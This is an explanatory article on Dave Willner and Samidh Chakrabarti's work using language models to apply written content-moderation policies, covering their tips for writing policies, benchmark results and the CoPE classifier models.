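# Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti on using language models to apply written content policy

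## The authors and the problem of applying moderation rules at scale

Content moderation is how an online platform finds material that breaks its rules and decides what to do with it. The rules are written in a content policy, which defines categories such as spam, nudity, threats and hate speech. Classification means deciding which of these categories, if any, a post belongs to. For most of the history of social media, people did this by reading posts, with help from software trained to copy their decisions.

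In January 2024, Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, two veterans of content moderation, proposed using a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can respond to written instructions, to apply moderation rules. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), they argued that an LLM can take in a platform's written policy along with a post and classify the post by that policy, though they thought the models of the day were too brittle, slow and expensive for routine use. Nearly two years later, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues made a stronger claim in *CoPE* (2025), where they presented their own model and wrote that it turns a machine-learning problem into "a policy writing task". Both papers rest on an explanation of why moderation had gone so badly before, and much of that explanation comes from Willner's own career.

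### The authors

Willner joined Facebook in 2008 and soon worked as a moderator. Aspen Digital's profile *Dave Willner* credits him with the company's first systematic content policies and with building the team that maintains them. At first, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, he and about a dozen colleagues worked from a one-page checklist, manually deleting pictures of naked people and posts that celebrated Hitler. The standards he began drafting eventually ran to hundreds of pages, and thousands of moderators enforced them, most of them employees of outside contractors. The rules and the workforce grew because of the volume of content to review. By late 2010, Facebook's members were flagging roughly two million items a week, according to NDTV's *Facebook wrestles with free speech and civility*, which profiled Willner's "hate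 and harassment team". Willner moved to Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team and left in 2021. He then went to OpenAI, first as a consultant and later as its first head of trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse.

Chakrabarti came from the product side and led civic engagement products at Google. He then founded Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which worked on elections and humanitarian crises, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Samidh Chakrabarti*. He ran civic integrity at Facebook from 2015 to 2021. When he and Willner wrote their 2024 article, both were non-resident fellows at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, where they had arrived separately with much the same idea. They have since founded a company, Zentropi, to develop it, so they were offering a new method themselves when they later described what was wrong with the old ones.

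### Moderation before language models

On a large platform, policy staff wrote the rules and frontline reviewers applied them, with very little freedom to use their own judgment. Chakrabarti and Willner describe the internal rules as "black and white codes". Thousands of reviewers had to reach the same decision on the same post, so policy staff tried to anticipate every edge case and told reviewers when to pass a post to someone more senior. According to Meta's *Detecting violations*, the company has over 15,000 reviewers, working in more than 80 languages.

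The oldest automation used keyword filters and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Both work well on material that someone has already found. To handle new material, platforms built traditional classifiers, machine-learning models that learn a category from thousands of labeled examples. These models do not take the written policy as input. Engineers train a classifier on posts that reviewers have marked as, say, hate speech or not hate speech, and it learns the statistical patterns that distinguish the two groups. It then gives each new post a score, in effect an estimate of how likely a reviewer would be to mark it as hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that, based on the score, deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer, whose decision becomes further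 training material.

Engineers judge such a system by its precision, the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and its recall, the share of policy-breaking items that it flags. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. At 90% recall the system catches 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. At 80% precision those 9,000 are four-fifths of everything it flagged, so it flagged 11,250 posts and got 2,250 of them wrong. Raising the score at which the system acts usually improves precision and costs recall. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which runs from 0 to 1:

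F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.85

All this assumes that somebody knows which 10,000 posts break the rules. In practice "somebody" means the reviewers again.

### Why a new rule takes months

Say the policy team decides that a certain new insult now counts as hate speech. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, writing from inside Meta, set out what typically has to happen before a classifier can learn a standard of this kind:

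1. Policy staff label a few hundred examples themselves, to fix what the rule means in practice.
2. They train expert reviewers to apply it, which takes a couple of months.
3. The reviewers start labeling, at a rate of a few hundred posts a week.
4. Policy staff check the labels and send some back for correction, often more than once. Each round adds several weeks.

Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand this way takes several months and multiplies the labeling bill by at least ten. Even if nobody makes a mistake, producing 3,000 labels at 300 a week takes ten weeks. Engineers can retrain the classifier only after that, and a few thousand examples may not be enough. Willner has spoken of tens of thousands, and Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) refers to "thousands, if not millions".

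Each of these accounts introduces a replacement for the process it describes, so its writers had some reason to make the process sound slow. But the accounts agree closely, and Meta complained about the delay years before it had an LLM to offer. In 2021 it responded with a system called Few-Shot Learner, which needed fewer examples and, the company said, adapted to a new kind of harmful content in weeks. So better engineering was already reducing some of the delay.

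When a platform changes a rule, its reviewers have to unlearn the old one. For weeks or months, they apply an older version of the policy than the written one, and the platform's classifiers apply a version that is older still. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) calls this a dependency problem, in which enforcement always trails the policy because any change to the definitions needs new training data.

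### Willner's diagnosis

In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, Willner argued that platforms moderate badly mainly because they are bad at classification, which better values would not fix. The text of the talk appears in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024). Critics tend to blame the companies' indifference, greed or bad values. Willner compared this debate to the problem of evil in theology, the puzzle of how a good and all-powerful God could allow suffering. He said the public argues over whether Mark Zuckerberg is good and overlooks the possibility that Zuckerberg is nowhere near all-powerful.

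Willner's clearest example is the dispute over breastfeeding photographs on Facebook around 2009 and 2010. For him, the hard problem was getting a moderation system to distinguish these photographs consistently from other nudity, and whether mothers should be able to post them was not a very interesting question. Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty. People can easily agree that members of a group may use a word about themselves, but a reviewer applying the rule must know who is speaking and to whom.

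Willner's evidence that people are bad at applying moderation rules is his own recollection. In his most striking example, Facebook had 12 full-time employees who had spent a year reporting images of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. When the company asked them to sort material into "report" and "do not report" without conferring, they agreed about 40% of the time. Willner added that most other areas were worse.

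He did not say how he counted agreement, which matters a good deal. When 12 people answer a yes-or-no question, pairs agree on average at least 45% of the time, the rate produced by an even six-six split. So if the figure is about right, it probably means that all 12 gave the same answer on 40% of the items. A fairly competent group of 12, each making the right call 93% of the time independently of the others, would be unanimous on about 42%. The story is therefore weak evidence that trained people cannot recognize abuse, and better evidence that modest error rates produce many mistakes across a large workforce. A reviewer who makes a thousand decisions a day and gets 7% of them wrong makes 70 mistakes a day.

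Reviewers are also limited by how much they can remember. In Willner's experience, a usable policy runs to five or six pages at most, because nobody can consult a hundred-page document a thousand times a day. Platforms still write much longer ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives the length of Meta's policy as 26,298 words, or around 50 pages at 500 words per page, compared with 3,014 words for the smaller network Bluesky. Specialization helps a little, since many reviewers handle only certain policy areas. But Willner said people read the rules, form a rough version that keeps them out of trouble with their boss, and keep using it after the rules change. Reviewers in different places may also interpret the same short phrase differently. When Facebook first sent nudity review to contractors in India, with an instruction to remove anything else "sexually explicit",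 the reviewers took down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

Reviewers also don't stay long. At Airbnb, outsourced trust and safety staff stayed about nine months on average. If they needed the couple of months of training that Meta gives its experts, more than a fifth of their time would pass before they were fully useful. This is only a rough comparison, since the companies and the grades of reviewer differ.

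Traditional classifiers inherit these problems because they predict what the same reviewers would have decided. Their scores also don't show which clause of the policy applies. A score of 95% means that a post resembles others that reviewers removed, so neither the engineer nor the user whose post was removed has any specific reasoning to dispute.

In the discussion after Willner's talk, included in the fuller transcript, *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), a law professor from Toronto objected to his separation of values from classification. The professor pointed out that applying a rule involves value judgments at every step, and that courts settle such questions for a time without ever finding a "correct" answer. Willner agreed that the two can't be fully separated, but he maintained that carrying out instructions, whatever they are, has a technical side, and that platforms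 do it poorly. His examples support only this narrower claim. The breastfeeding case fits it well, but the Indian case fits less well because the reviewers there may have been competently applying a different idea of decency.

### The first trials with GPT-4

OpenAI released its LLM GPT-4 in March 2023, but its staff had access to it from August 2022. Willner recalled that moderation was one of the first things they tried. Within a week or two, he and a couple of engineers had the model reading a policy document and making decisions that matched his more than 90% of the time.

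That result was an impressive sign that the idea was worth pursuing, but it is weak as a measurement. It relied on one man's judgment, and he reported neither the number of posts nor how many of them broke the rules. When violations are rare, a high rate of agreement is easy to reach. In the earlier example of a million posts, a system that flagged nothing would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time.

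OpenAI made the method public in August 2023 in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*, which lists Willner in its acknowledgments. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small number of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the guideline, without access to the experts' labels. The experts look at the disagreements and prompt the model to explain its labels. Sometimes the model has misapplied a clear rule, but often the rule was ambiguous, so the experts rewrite it and run the model again, repeating this until they are satisfied. A platform with a lot of content can then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller and cheaper model.

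OpenAI said that this cut the cycle of developing a policy from months to hours. The saving is plausible, because the loop removes the slowest steps in Liu and colleagues' sequence, training the reviewers and waiting for their labels. It also lets policy writers test a given wording. Before, they could only guess how moderators would react to it, which Willner likened to astrology. However, the steps OpenAI listed don't include testing the finished policy on posts that weren't used to revise it, and a policy that experts have adjusted until the model gets 50 examples right may do worse on the next 50.

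OpenAI also published a chart in which GPT-4 labeled content about as well as lightly trained people, but less well than experienced, well-trained moderators. Just Security took this as an argument for hiring such moderators and paying them enough to stay, which the companies had declined to do for 15 years. Willner conceded at Harvard that there should probably be more investment, but he doubted that any amount of spending on the older technology would have produced results people liked. The chart counts somewhat against him because it suggests that training and experience did improve classification, at least on the categories OpenAI tested. It doesn't show whether a platform could find and keep 15,000 people of that quality.

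These trials and the model they used are now dated. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems, with AI taking the lead only where it has consistently beaten existing methods in tests. Meta reported that in early testing on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's own experts still write the policies.

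## Writing a policy that a language model can apply

In their January 2024 article, Willner and Chakrabarti argued that an LLM can automate the central task of moderation. They expected a model to be easier to set up than a large team of reviewers, quicker to redirect when the rules change, and more consistent as volume grows. It would also spare people some of the psychological harm of the work. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a team at Spotify (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) later gave the approach that name because the policy text becomes part of the prompt, the instructions given to the model.

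Willner and Chakrabarti found the method brittle in practice. LLMs lack people's intuitive sense of social norms and tend to lose track of long instructions. Policy writers therefore have to write specifically for the model, and the two men knew of few best practices for this skill. They offered six tips for off-the-shelf models, which have no extra training in moderation.

### The six tips

1. Write the policy in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type in plain text. Markdown is common on the web and so in the text that LLMs learn from, and the formatting seems to help a model relate one section to another. Key terms should be in bold wherever they appear.
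2. Order the categories like a series of sieves. A model tends to put a post into the first category that fits, so the post never reaches the later ones. Common categories should come first, which often means starting with what the platform allows. A category that the platform can't afford to miss should move up, and a special case should come before the general one, as with child sexual abuse material and sexual content.
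3. Tell the model to reason step by step, and explain how each new section relates to the previous ones, so that the model can follow the logic in order.
4. Define key concepts separately and use them as building blocks. Without a list of protected groups, for example, a model may neglect gender or start protecting hobbyists.
5. Make the categories granular. Hate speech, threats, harassment and slurs should each have a section, because when a model misapplies one long "prohibited speech" section, it is hard to tell which part confused it.
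6. List what each category excludes as well as what it includes, with the exclusions first. Most content doesn't belong in any given category, and the near misses show the model where the boundary lies.

Willner and Chakrabarti based these six tips on their own experiments and careers, and they gave no measurements. For instance, they wrote that policies without Markdown generally did worse, but they didn't say how much worse, on which model or on how many posts. Their experience makes the tips a sensible starting point, but a policy writer can't tell from it which tips matter most.

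### The hate speech policy

To illustrate the tips, Willner and Chakrabarti published parts of a hate speech policy. It begins with definitions. Twelve traits, including race, nationality, religion, disability and gender, are protected characteristics, and a group of people who share one is a protected class. Seven others, including profession, hobby and political party, are non-protected. Then come four categories:

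| Label | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HS0 | Non-Hateful Text | No mention of a protected class or characteristic, or only neutral or positive mentions |
| HS1 | Hate Crime Text | Planning, organizing or coordinating illegal acts against protected people |
| HS2 | Dehumanizing Hate Text | Celebrating or wishing harm to a protected group, or treating its members as less than fully human |
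| HS3 | Contextualized Hate Text | Hateful language inside a passage that describes a situation and isn't hateful as a whole |

The model checks HS0 first and stops if that category fits the content. Otherwise it picks the most severe category that applies, from HS1 (most severe) to HS3 (least severe).

Suppose someone posts "I'm going to beat up the first Muslim I see at the station." The post mentions a religious group in a hostile way, so it isn't HS0. It doesn't clearly match the definition of HS1, because one person making a threat isn't obviously planning or organizing anything. But the list of inclusions under HS1 has "threatening violence", so the post is HS1. If the threat were against journalists, the post would be HS0, because profession isn't a protected characteristic. That result is reasonable for a hate speech policy, but the platform then needs a separate policy on threats.

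The second post is a news report: "The councillor resigned after calling a Roma neighbor a" followed by a slur. A slur is a negative mention, so HS0 doesn't apply. The reporter isn't planning a crime or wishing anyone harm, which leaves HS3, the right answer. But if the councillor had called Roma people vermin, the quote would dehumanize a protected group. A model that attributed the quote to the reporter would find that HS2 applied and choose it over HS3 because it is more severe. Willner and Chakrabarti advise putting special cases first, which suggests checking HS3 earlier.

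The third post reads "People from country X are terrible drivers." Nationality is a protected characteristic and the mention is negative, so the post isn't HS0. It involves no crime, no wish for harm and no denial of anyone's humanity, and it doesn't report someone else's words. The instructions give the model no label for a post that fits none of the four categories, so it has to pick a wrong one or invent an answer. A full version of the policy might have a category for insults and stereotypes. The definitions include "derogatory slur", a term that none of the four published categories uses.

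The "includes" list under HS1 also has a misplaced item. The last entry, about planning genocide against non-protected or unidentified people, is described as not HS1 and belongs among the exclusions. HS2 refers to a "protected category group", but the policy defines the term "protected class", so the example breaks the fourth tip. A model might apply the policy correctly despite both mistakes. But two very experienced policy writers made them in a policy with four categories, in an article about how to write such policies well. A platform that revises dozens of categories every few months will make many more.

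### The limits they admitted

Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledged that such policies can take a lot of work to write and maintain, and can be so redundant that people struggle to read them. In HS1 alone, four of the eight items in its two lists repeat the same long phrase about non-protected and unidentified people.

They thought new models that specialize in reading policies could overcome the other limits of general-purpose LLMs, their cost and slowness. CoPE was their later attempt to build such a model. Cost still mattered in 2026. In *ModerationBench*, a test described in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, classifying 4,000 posts with Google's Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. The higher figure is about 1.2 cents a post, or roughly $12,000 a day for a platform with a million posts a day. Gemma 4, which anyone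 can download and run, classified about 49 posts with images a minute on the researchers' own machines.

### Detailed rules on Bluesky

*ModerationBench* is also the best available test of the idea behind most of the tips, that models do better with precise rules. The researchers labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand, then gave the models Bluesky's policy in increasing detail, starting with short definitions of each label and adding the reasons for the rules, the specific rules and the exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers borrowed detailed rules from Hive, whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human labelers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

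A quarter of the posts were a random sample, and only about 27 of those 1,000 were unsafe. On this sample, Gemini 3.5 had the best F1, 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. At the precision and recall behind these scores, Gemini would catch 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flag about 15 safe ones. Bluesky's system would catch three and wrongly flag no safe ones, a trade-off that some platforms might choose. Gemini clearly found more, but with so few unsafe posts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about a half to four-fifths. The researchers, who weren't expert moderators, also decided themselves what counted as unsafe. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an F1 of only 0.41 with the same policy.

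The same researchers tried replacing the detailed rules with past decisions, giving the models ten typical posts for each label. Gemini did about as well as it had with the rules, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost roughly three times as much. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that finds the 16 past cases most like a new post and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. Moderators can therefore change the policy by relabeling cases. After one such change, the system's precision was 80–87% across four risk levels, against 40–57% for a model working from the written policy alone. However, it was tested on the platform's own posts and needed 40,000 labeled cases.

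### Format and wording

The reason for the Markdown tip is plausible, but a test of five models did not support the tip. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), collections of training text draw heavily on sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown, although nobody has published the exact share. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave the five models between 10 and 160 instructions at once, in Markdown, plain text, prose and tables. None of the models did reliably better with Markdown, and one did better with plain text.

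With 80 instructions, no model followed all of them in any format. This result is a limited guide to how models would handle a platform's long policy. Eliav's instructions were mechanical, such as including or avoiding a certain word, and every one applied to every answer, while only a few of a platform's rules bear on any one post. When the *ModerationBench* researchers asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each model left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited.

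In a test closer to the moderation task, Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify requests from a dataset of 2,115 playlist requests on a music platform, using several versions of the same policy. The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordiest was the least. The benefit may therefore come from clear structure, whether or not it is in Markdown. In a separate test, accuracy rose on average as they added facts and examples to the policy, though not evenly across categories. Wordiness seems to reduce accuracy even though added information improves it, which is a reason to doubt the repetitive style of the HS1 lists.

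They also compared a version with altered punctuation and a more concise one. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but the two versions led to different decisions on some requests. An editor who only tidies a policy may therefore change whose posts a platform removes, without a noticeable change in overall accuracy. Palla and colleagues recommended recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

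A policy that works on one model may also fail on another. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave several small models the same instructions and posts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful content. These models are old and weak by late-2026 standards, but a platform that switches models would still be wise to test its policy again.

### Reasoning and quoted hate speech

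The news report about the councillor depends on the difference between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make this distinction in counterspeech, posts that repeat a hateful claim to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. When they instead asked it whether a post was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.89% of the counterspeech.

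Gligorić and colleagues then wrote a prompt that defined the distinction, gave examples and told the model to think step by step. False flags fell to 1.55%, but the share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught also fell slightly, from 80% to 77.6%. The definition and instruction alone brought false flags down to 5.41%, and the examples alone to 5.02%. Step-by-step reasoning probably accounts for some of the remaining improvement, but they didn't test it by itself.

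Newer models still make this mistake. Gligorić told a 2025 Stanford conference that even the latest commercial models typically confuse counterspeech with hateful speech in at least 15–20% of cases (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) tested four recent Chinese models. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misjudged about 16% of posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it (27 of 173). Its explanations often identified the words as a quotation but still condemned them.

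Many current models reason before answering without being told to, and the effect on moderation is mixed. In Hu's tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in reasoning wrongly flagged about 17% of harmless content, down from 85%, but missed 21% of harmful content, up from 8%.

### Definitions

Willner and Chakrabarti had warned that a model without a definition of protected groups might neglect gender. Wang and Song found this problem, and found that a definition didn't solve it. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven different groups, so that only the target changed. All four models had an average accuracy above 95% across hateful and harmless sentences. But one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but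 the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that listed sex. The gap for women shrank only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. For immigrants, whom the definition didn't list, Hy4's gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model passed statements it had previously caught, and the reason given in its output was that immigrants weren't on the list. A definition can therefore change a model's decisions in ways its writer didn't intend, for example by leaving out a group. Willner and Chakrabarti's list of protected characteristics also leaves out immigration status.

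### The untested tips

There seems to be no direct test of three of the tips: ordering categories as sieves, making them granular, and putting exclusions before inclusions. Order can affect a model's answers. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models to rate the sentiment of movie reviews on a five-point scale, and reversing the scale's numbering changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the answers. But this doesn't show that models favor the first category that fits, which the sieve tip assumes.

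The sieve method also gives each post a single label, while many posts break several rules at once. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested models on such posts and found that they tend to catch the common violation and miss the rarer one in the same post. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 overall, but only 0.54 when every category counted equally. These misses would matter to a platform that treats threats differently from insults, but may not matter to one that only needs to decide whether to remove a post.

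The Bluesky results offer only hints about granularity and exclusions. Two models often disagreed about whether a post was "sexual", "figurative" or "porn", so finer categories create more boundaries to get wrong. When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness, and the second more often cited the exceptions to it. This suggests that exceptions influence the outcome, but it isn't evidence that they work better at the top of the list. A researcher could easily test that by running the same posts through two orderings of one policy and comparing the labels.

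## CoPE, a small model trained to follow any policy

Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledged that better policy writing couldn't make general-purpose LLMs cheaper or faster. In the Harvard talk that Iyer published, Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store: it gets you there, but it's very expensive and most people don't have one.

### Cost and speed

Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, costs cents per request, and that large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a day. At one cent each, a billion decisions a day would cost $10 million. Few platforms could pay that, because they earn very little from any single post and their moderation teams rarely get priority for the company's hardware.

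Prices have since fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has dropped about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At 0.04 cents each, a billion decisions a day would cost $400,000 a day. That figure is only an illustration, because Roodman and Bye studied mathematics, science and games, and a moderation model has to read a policy along with every post. The rate also varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

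A platform saves this money only if it accepts the same performance. The best model on *ModerationBench* in 2026 still cost up to 1.2 cents a post, slightly more than the one cent assumed here. Platforms that always want the best model are getting better decisions without paying less. Cost is therefore a weaker argument for a small model than it was in 2024, though it still matters for a platform with billions of posts.

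Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote that a model that takes more than 100 milliseconds can't filter posts in real time. A platform using a slower model has to check posts after publishing them or keep its users waiting. They report only that their own model takes under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-center chip, which doesn't show that it meets the 100-millisecond limit.

### From a Stanford project to a product

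Their answer was a small LLM that only applies policies. They were already training such models at Stanford in early 2024 and later moved the work to their company, Zentropi. The first model, CoPE-A, came out in July 2025, according to *Zentropi CoPE* by ROOST, an organization that develops and shares open-source safety tools.

Willner and Chakrabarti now sell the approach they advocate through their company, Zentropi. On its page about its second model, *CoPE-B-A4B*, the company offers a hosted service with a free tier and tools for writing policies. Zentropi requires a commercial license for the version that handles images and video. Anyone can download the text models and test them, but nearly all the published accuracy figures come from the company or its founders.

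CoPE-A is a modified version of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). CoPE-A's makers say this is about 1% of the size of a frontier model. It takes a policy and a post, and outputs 1 if the post fits the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Much of its speed comes from answering with a single character, since a model that reasons first may write thousands of words before deciding.

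### Contradictory Example Training

Willner argues that even frontier models tend to classify posts according to their safety training, whatever policy they are given. Traditional classifiers have a similar weakness, because they learn what hate speech usually looks like. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict each other.

Take the post "People from country X are terrible drivers", which fitted none of the four categories in the 2024 hate speech policy. In contradictory training, the same post might appear three times:

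| Policy | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Strict: bans negative generalizations about any nationality, religion or gender | 1 |
| Permissive: bans only threats of violence against those groups | 0 |
| Strict, with "nationality" deleted | 0 |

If a model has learned to treat insults to foreigners as hateful, it answers 1 every time and gets two of the three wrong. A model that always answers 0 gets the first wrong. A model has to use the text of the policy to get all three right.

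The third policy is important because a model could handle the first two more crudely, by estimating how strict the policy is and how nasty the post is, then comparing the two. In the third, deleting one word reverses the answer but hardly changes how strict the policy sounds.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used both kinds of contrast. They covered seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, harassment, violent threats, drug sales and toxicity, which they defined narrowly as incivility toward other people in the conversation. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from highly permissive to extremely strict, all in different words. For some subjects, they also made three to five more versions of each policy by removing definitions or subcategories without changing the rest of the wording. They concluded that the model couldn't succeed by memorizing patterns or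 relying on cultural assumptions. That conclusion seems too strong for the subjects without the finer variations, where the cruder skill might still work fairly well.

The training set had about 60,000 labels. They are meant to teach the model the general skill of following a written policy, so a platform shouldn't need new labels when it changes its rules, as it would with a traditional classifier.

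### Binocular Labeling

This training only works if each policy gives one right answer for each post. If a policy is vague, the contradictory labels are partly noise, and the model can fall back on general ideas about what seems offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wanted deterministic policies, which lead independent readers to label the same posts the same way. Their threshold was an F1 of 0.9 between readers. A ban on "offensive content about protected groups" is too vague, but a ban on calls for violence comes closer if it defines violence and lists the groups. They left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Willner gives "this feels creepy" as an example of a rule that a machine may be unable to apply.

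Their method for writing these policies, Binocular Labeling, also produced most of the labels:

1. A person writes a policy.
2. An LLM, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4, labels the same posts under each version.
4. People set aside the posts whose two labels match. They review only the mismatches and choose the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
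5. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguities they found, then repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

Suppose the tool labels 1,000 posts under each version and flags 100 each time, 91 of them the same. The F1 is 0.91. The tool flags nine posts only under one version and nine only under the other, so people have to read those 18 posts instead of all 1,000.

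However, nobody reads the other 982. The method finds policy wording that GPT-4 interprets differently when it is rephrased, but it misses any misreading that both versions share. Suppose a policy allows people to quote a slur in order to condemn it, but GPT-4 treats the quotation as hate speech under both versions. The labels match, so CoPE learns the mistake as the right answer, and a test set labeled the same way would count it as correct. This is a realistic worry because GPT-4 often mistook mentions for uses in Gligorić and colleagues' tests. Reviewing a random sample of the matching labels would help estimate how common such errors are, but the final round of human correction also concentrated on disagreements.

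The stopping rule also shows only that one tool gives consistent answers under two wordings, whereas determinism, as the paper defines it, concerns agreement between people. GPT-4 might apply a rule consistently even when human readers disagree about how to apply it. Chakrabarti and colleagues report no test of their finished policies with independent readers.

### The 2025 results

In December 2025, they compared CoPE-A with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and published these F1 scores:

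| Test | CoPE-A | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal set | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, outside set (Ethos) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity, internal set | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content, internal set | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm, internal set | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment, internal set | 0.73 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so these results are mainly of historical interest. But they showed that a model small enough to run on one graphics chip could match a far larger one at this task. The harassment gap is so wide because GPT-4o caught only 17% of the harassment, although everything it flagged broke the policy.

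Ethos is the most informative test because other researchers collected and labeled its posts. CoPE-A only tied with GPT-4o on Ethos, and it barely beat two models with fixed categories, LlamaGuard3 (0.83) and ShieldGemma (0.82). On the internal hate speech set, it had beaten LlamaGuard3 by 17 points and ShieldGemma by 11. The gap may be smaller on Ethos because Ethos uses a fairly conventional idea of hate speech, which the fixed categories already cover. The internal tests may also have favored CoPE-A, because their policies, though new to it, were written by the same team and based on the same original policies as its training examples.

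### CoPE-B

Zentropi released CoPE-B in May 2026. It is a modified version of Google's Gemma 4 with 25 billion parameters, but it uses only about 4 billion at a time, which keeps it fast. It needs a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few volunteer moderators will own. It can read about 32 times as much text as CoPE-A, enough for Meta's entire policy.

Zentropi tested it against a long list of models. The ones that matter most here are CoPE-A, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the unmodified Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for applying written policies. The F1 scores were:

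| Subject | CoPE-B | CoPE-A | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
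| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from toxicity and violence. On the other five subjects, GPT-5.4 averages 0.84 and CoPE-B 0.82. In the toxicity test, GPT-5.4 caught every violating post, but 59% of the posts it flagged didn't break the policy. It may have applied an everyday idea of toxicity instead of Zentropi's narrow one, which would support Willner's claim that frontier models don't really follow the policy. But CoPE-B also learned from labels that Zentropi produced, so it may just have learned how the company reads its own policies. Having outsiders label the same posts by the same policy would help show which explanation is right.

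The test sets also appear to be small. Zentropi doesn't give their size, but the recall scores of all 18 models are consistent with 39 violating posts in the violence test, 33 in the toxicity test and 30 in the drugs test. If so, CoPE-B caught 31 of the 39 violating posts in the violence test, and its true recall could plausibly be from 65% to 89%. Its lead of 0.01 over CoPE-A therefore means very little, and its lead of 0.03 over GPT-5.4 may be due to chance. The gap between CoPE-B and GPT-5.4 on toxicity is probably real, because GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 47 posts and CoPE-B about nine.

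The choice of test set and labels matters even more. CoPE-A had an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech in the 2025 paper but 0.81 on the relabeled 2026 test set, and its toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.77. Both drops are larger than most gaps between the leading models.

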